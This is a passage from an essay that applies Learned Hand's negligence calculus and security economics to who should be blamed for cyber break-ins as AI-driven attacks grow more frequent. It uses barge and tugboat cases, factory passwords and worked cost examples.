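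Automated attacks can make an optional precaution necessary by increasing the number of attempts a firm faces, even if its equipment hasn't changed. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the precaution would stop it, the precaution reduces the annual risk by about one percentage point at two attempts a year and about three at six. Hand similarly observed that barges are more dangerous when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded.

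This is hard to apply to real firms, mainly because nobody has published a count of the attempts a typical small firm faces. The attacker's break-even model gives good reason to expect more attempts, and the NCSC has reported a rise. The wholesaler's owner can therefore know that the risk is growing, but not whether it has passed 1.5 points.

The calculation should also include other people's losses. Hand called a loose barge "a menace to those about her". If the break-in would cost the wholesaler's customers and suppliers another $150,000, the total loss is $350,000, and reducing the annual risk by even one percentage point is worth $3,500 a year. The owner should then take the precaution even at the lower risk, without any increase from AI, but would still skip it if counting only the firm's own losses.

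AI can make precautions less burdensome as well as make harm more likely. Not knowing about a flaw is a weaker excuse when an AI scan can find one for about £32, as in the UK government trial, although somebody still has to check the findings and fix the flaws.

### Common practice as a defence

An owner might reply that similar firms do no better. Murphy and Stone cite figures in which 60% of UK businesses had not adopted two-factor login, so a firm without it is in the majority.

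Hand had rejected a defence like this fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The Tj Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were each towing three coal barges from Virginia towards New York when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. A government station broadcast weather forecasts by radio twice a day, and the evening forecast would have led a prudent captain to seek shelter. Neither tug received it, because the owner had not supplied radios and the captains' own sets weren't working. Only one towing company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, although a suitable set was cheap and fairly reliable.

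The court held the tugs liable anyway. Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". American courts were still citing the decision in 2023.

Common practice still matters. Hand accepted that what most people do is usually reasonable, and in this case some tugs had radios and others did not, so there was no settled custom to overrule. Similarly, enough businesses use two-factor login to show that it is practical, so being in the majority does not excuse those that don't. Failing to replace a working industrial controller as soon as its support ends is easier to excuse, because few operators have managed to do so, often for good reasons.

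### Who could have prevented the harm

The Hand test can show that somebody should have taken a precaution without showing who. To decide that, it helps to know who controls a system and who bears the loss when it fails. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson used cash-machine fraud as an example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered far more fraud than American banks, even though they spent more on security.

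Anderson drew the general lesson in *The Threat* that things break "when Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure". He also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might spend $100 to protect their own computer from viruses, but not even $1 to stop it being used against Amazon. Mirai's victims were in Bob's position. Dyn's customers had their websites knocked offline, while the owners of the hijacked cameras may have noticed nothing.

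Anderson and Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* gives the usual legal answer, which is to put liability on whoever can best manage the risk. For a shared factory password, that is the maker. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cameras and could give each one its own password for 50 cents, or $50,000 in all. If it doesn't, buyers have to change the password themselves. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 17,000 hours in total, and many buyers will never do it.

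Makers had commercial reasons to leave security to buyers. Anderson and Moore compare software to a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars worth $2,000 from bad ones worth $1,000. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't check, so sellers withdraw the good cars and the price falls towards $1,000. A camera maker that spends more on security faces the same problem, and it can often earn more by being first to market. These pressures don't excuse the maker's choice, because the harm falls on other people.

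Makers can bear only so much responsibility, though. A flaw in a popular product can affect millions of customers, and Anderson and Moore doubt that even Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable to all of them. Makers also can't do some tasks themselves, such as closing a login page that an installer opened. The table shows one possible way to divide responsibility.

| Party | What it controls | Hardest failure to excuse |
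|---|---|---|
| Makers | Factory settings, patches, length of support | Shipping the same password on every unit |
| Operators | Settings, installation of patches, internet exposure | Ignoring a warning about a particular system |
| Buyers who set budgets | Money for upkeep and replacement | Buying equipment with no money to maintain it |
| AI developers | Testing, safeguards, access to their models | Releasing a capable model without checking how intruders could use it |
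| Governments | Minimum rules, shared help, their own systems | Demanding standards that their departments don't meet |

The people who operate an organisation's systems often do not set its budget, so a technician who has asked three times for a new firewall is not to blame for the old one. In evidence to the UK Parliament, Horne said that budget-setters have to choose between adopting new technology and replacing legacy systems, and that replacement "might not give any advance on their mission". He said this was a challenge for government as well as business, and that the NCSC had begun to direct a stronger message at boardrooms.

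AI developers profit from models that intruders misuse, while the victims pay for the damage, so Anderson's lesson applies to them too. Developers can test a model before releasing it and, if they host it themselves, close abusers' accounts. But one careful developer cannot protect the wholesaler, because an intruder can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one. Developers can also reduce the harm by helping makers find flaws before intruders do. Horne has said AI could improve security in the long run if technology suppliers use it for this kind of work, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*.

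Governments criticise old technology while running a great deal of it. *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reports that MPs warned in a November 2026 survey that the UK was unprepared for future threats, soon after a House of Lords committee had attacked the government's preparations. A government that underfunds the replacement of its own old systems can still be right that a factory password is dangerous, but it has less standing to blame a small firm for saving money.

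More blame for one party does not have to mean less for another. In the Carroll Towing case, the barge's owner and two other companies shared the loss from the sinking. A break-in also involves a criminal, who chose to do the damage and is more to blame than anyone who failed to prevent it.

### Weaknesses that were already inexcusable

Anyone who ships or keeps a shared factory password has had ten years' warning since Mirai, so a critic could say that AI has not changed their responsibility.

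The Hand test supports the critic. If changing a password takes $10 of somebody's time and a break-in would cost $200,000, the test requires the change if it lowers the yearly risk of a break-in by more than one in 20,000. An exposed camera with a password on Mirai's list was very likely to be hijacked. Even without any AI, if only one hijacking in 100 had led to a $200,000 loss, the risk would have been about 200 times the threshold.

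AI makes the most difference to weaknesses that a fixed script could not have used, such as an old handover note, an account with slightly too many rights or an obscure refrigeration program. A small firm could once reasonably assume that nobody would spend days looking for these. An AI agent may now find all three in an afternoon, so that assumption is no longer a good excuse. AI makes the least difference to factory passwords, the example people usually give, because fixed scripts could already use them.

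### Owners who cannot afford the precaution

A $3,000 precaution is a small expense for a bank and a serious one for a charity. Hand's formula gives the same result for both, because it compares the cost with the total expected loss regardless of who pays. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, proposes comparing people in pairs instead, starting with the person who would bear the largest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss.

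The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a solo dentist would have to pay the $3,000, and the precaution would save 6,000 patients an average of $1 each. The patients' combined savings are $6,000, so by total the dentist should pay. In a pairwise comparison, the dentist's $3,000 outweighs the $1 saved by any patient, so the dentist doesn't have to pay. But if the risk to one patient amounts to an expected loss of $4,000, perhaps because a delay could ruin their treatment, the dentist should pay under either method.

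Pairwise comparison favors small operators, but it could also excuse harm spread thinly over millions of people, however large the total. Makers have no excuse for weak defaults under either method, because adding 50 cents to the price of each camera puts no serious burden on anyone. This fits the idea that liability should fall on whoever can manage the risk most easily.

Hand did not require every precaution that might help. He wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and the court required someone on board only during working hours in daylight. By the same reasoning, nobody should blame a twenty-person wholesaler for having no one to watch its network at 3 a.m., but it can easily close an unused login page.

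Governments and trade bodies can also make precautions cheaper. According to O'Sullivan, Scotland Excel, which buys services for Scottish councils, launched a £13 million arrangement for security monitoring that all 32 councils can use. A council that ignores an affordable service has less excuse than one that had to build its own.

### Attackers who defeat good defences too

Better attackers can make a precaution less worthwhile. Suppose a breach would cost a firm $200,000, and a precaution cuts the yearly risk of one from 4% to 1%. The precaution saves the firm an expected $6,000 a year, so reasonable care requires it if it costs $3,000 a year. If AI raises the risk to 20% without the precaution and 19.5% with it, the expected saving falls to $1,000 a year, and reasonable care no longer requires it.

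GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened range in every run, which lends weight to the objection that hardening may not stop a capable model. But the model started with a connection to an unmonitored network. The FortiGate intruder usually moved on after finding patched services and closed connections, and even a capable model cannot guess passwords on a login page that is no longer online. The objection is therefore strongest against extra hardening inside an unmonitored network, and weak against taking login pages offline and changing passwords.

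The barge case suggests a fair way to treat owners who could not have prevented the initial failure. The court thought an attendant could not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored any protest. It blamed the owner only for the sinking, which an attendant could have prevented. Similarly, a firm is not to blame for a break-in that no reasonable defence would have stopped, but it may be to blame for losing its records if it kept no offline backup.

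### Hindsight

After a break-in, it is easy to see which fault let the intruder in and how little it would have cost to fix, but beforehand that fault may have been one of hundreds. Suppose a firm has 200 known faults that each cost $500 to fix, and a 10% yearly risk of a $200,000 break-in, spread evenly among them. Each fault then accounts for an average loss of $100 a year, so fixing any one of them costs more than it saves that year. But if an intruder uses one, the firm will seem to have lost $200,000 to save $500.

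Leaving faults unfixed is harder to excuse if the owner could have told which ones mattered. Suppose a system has 200 faults with a combined expected loss of $20,000 a year. If ten of them account for half of that, each of the ten costs the firm an average of $1,000 a year, and the owner should fix them. Checking which faults are exposed to the internet and which are in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws helps identify the ten. An owner who did neither can't claim that the important faults were clear only in hindsight.

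Courts and investigators can also look at what people did at the time. In the tugboat case, four other tows had taken shelter because of an earlier and milder forecast, good evidence that the danger was visible before the storm. An organisation's own records can provide similar evidence. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. O'Sullivan reports that the Accounts Commission, which audits Scottish councils, found that the council had known about many of the exploited vulnerabilities since 2021–22 and had never fixed them. That finding does not depend on hindsight, although the council might still plead a lack of money or staff.

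### Fear of liability and disclosure

If admitting a break-in leads to blame and lawsuits, some victims will keep quiet, and defenders will learn less about how intruders work. Companies already have a reason to stay silent. Anderson and Moore cite research which found that a breach is more likely to hurt a company's share price if it exposes confidential information.

Suppose a firm would face $100,000 in claims if it reported a break-in, and has a 20% chance of discovery if it hides one. Hiding the break-in then costs $20,000 on average. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, a court or regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $400,000 for concealment. If reporting promptly halved the firm's liability to $50,000, a penalty of just over $150,000 would be enough. Leniency for firms that report can therefore partly replace heavy fines.

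Basing liability on a firm's failure to take basic precautions, rather than on the break-in itself, would also help, because a firm with good passwords and current patches would have less to fear from reporting. Borderline firms would still be unsure whether a court would find their precautions adequate, and some would probably still hide what happened. This is a reason to design liability carefully, but it doesn't affect whether leaving a factory password in place was excusable.

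Makers also need encouragement to disclose flaws. Anderson and Moore describe research in which publishing flaws made software companies respond faster and reduced the number of reported flaws over time, although attacks increased. If liability led companies to search less for flaws or hide those they found, owners would lose much of that benefit.

### Cheap fixes and costly ones

The argument from cheap precautions weakens as the precaution gets more expensive. The table uses the same illustrative $200,000 loss and spreads the $400,000 price of a new control system over ten years.

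| Precaution | Cost per year | Cut in yearly risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a factory password | $10 | 0.005 points |
| Isolating an old system | $3,000 | 1.5 points |
| Replacing a control system | $40,000 | 20 points |

Even if AI tripled an operator's yearly risk from 5% to 15%, a replacement that removed all of it would prevent only $30,000 a year in average losses, so security alone would not justify its $40,000 cost. Isolation would be easy to justify if it cut the risk from 15% to 3%, because it would prevent $24,000 a year in losses for $3,000. Replacing the isolated controller could then save only another $6,000 a year. An operator therefore has a reasonable excuse for keeping an old controller only if they have isolated it.

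The excuse is weaker when a failure would hurt many people. If an attack on a town's water supply would cause $5 million of harm, the remaining 3% annual risk is an expected loss of $150,000 a year, and the operator should replace the controller even after isolating it. Raising the money and doing the work safely may take several years. Until then, it is fairer to judge the operator by whether it has isolated the controller and set a funded date for replacing it.
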